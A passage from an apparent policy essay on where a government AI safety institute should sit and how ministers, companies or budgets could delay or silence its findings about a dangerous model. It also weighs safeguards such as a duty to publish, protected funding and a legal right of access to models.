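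If the institute sits inside the promoting ministry, the minister can ask for a second round of tests that takes two weeks, and the company can release the model before the tests are finished. The finding then doesn't delay the release, even though nobody has suppressed it. But this minister may hear about the danger within hours and probably knows the company's chief executive. If the finding is alarming enough, the minister might be able to delay the release by telephone faster than any formal procedure could.

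Asking for more tests could also be the right decision. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous in this way, and the institute's tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the tests would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so only about a third of the warnings would be correct. A minister could therefore order a retest either honestly or to protect the company, and outsiders could not tell which. This model would not have to wait for the retest, unlike a reactor or an oil platform that needs a permit.

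*Double reporting* would let the head of the institute take the finding to a second minister, perhaps the one responsible for national security. Norway's oil inspectors had a similar second route from 1979. Double reporting helps only if either minister can approve publication alone. If both must agree, either can keep the finding secret, and the institute may be worse off than with one minister. The promoting ministry would probably also keep control of the institute's money, as Norway's petroleum ministry controlled the directorate's administration.

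In a *separate ministry*, the institute would answer to a minister with no target for AI investment. The growth minister could still object, but would have to do so in front of cabinet colleagues, which could lead to long arguments. The new ministry could also have its own reason to withhold findings. A security ministry, for example, may want to study a model's ability to break into power grids before disclosing that ability.

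An *independent commission* could publish its warning on the first day. Legislators might punish it in the next budget, but that would be too late to affect this release. In the United States the president could probably dismiss its members, even though the statute said otherwise. Publication would put real pressure on the company, because customers and investors would read the warning. But the company could release the model anyway and refuse to share the next one, so the most independent institute could have less to publish than the others.

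Changing the arrangement therefore affects who can silence the institute much more than who can stop a model's release. That would change if the institute could legally pause a release for 30 days. A retest would then delay the release, and the company and the growth minister would be the ones in a hurry. The choice of ministry would matter about as much as it did for oil rigs and reactors. The opposite danger, that an over-cautious commission would pause every release for the full 30 days, would matter about as much as it did there too.

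### Protections that don't need a split

A government that wants to keep its institute where it is could still make it harder to silence. The most useful change is probably a *duty to publish*. The law could require the institute to publish its main conclusion on the day a model comes out and a fuller report within a month or two. The institute would leave out details that would help attackers, but would have to state who asked for each omission. Under such a law, CAISSI could not have gone quiet legally. But the duty would not help if a company refused to submit its model, and nervous staff could comply by publishing a summary with very little in it.

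Fixed terms for the institute's head, with dismissal only for good cause, would discourage ministers from replacing someone who brought bad news. A minister could still narrow the institute's work or deal with a more agreeable deputy. American courts might not uphold the limit on dismissal, and a government could be unable to remove a poor head for several years.

*Protected funding* would prevent quick budget cuts meant to punish an institute. A legislature could set the budget for five years at a time, but starting from CAISSI's $10 million would lock in a budget too small for the institute to do its job. Costs also change quickly in AI, so a budget that looked generous in the first year might not pay for enough computing power in the fifth. Fees from AI companies could grow with the industry, but the institute would then depend on the companies it tests.

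Ministers could also agree to put any delay in writing. A minister who wanted a retest before publication would have to tell a parliamentary committee why, in private if necessary. This would help to distinguish honest caution from an attempt to protect a company, with few drawbacks. It would help less if the committee's members were as keen on growth as the minister.

*Conflict-of-interest rules* could restrict staff from moving between the institute and AI companies and stop officials from holding jobs at both. These rules address personal ties, which would remain even if the institute moved to another ministry. If the rules are too strict, the institute will struggle to hire people who understand the models.

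All of these measures protect an institute's findings, but a company can prevent the institute from finding anything by withholding its model. A legal right of access to models therefore matters at least as much, and an institute could have one whichever ministry it belonged to. This right would be weaker in a country like Britain, where foreign developers might delay a release to avoid the tests, than in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Even with full access and a duty to publish, the institute in the example could only warn people about the model. Stopping the release would require a further legal power, and legislators would have to decide whether to give it to the minister who wants AI to grow.
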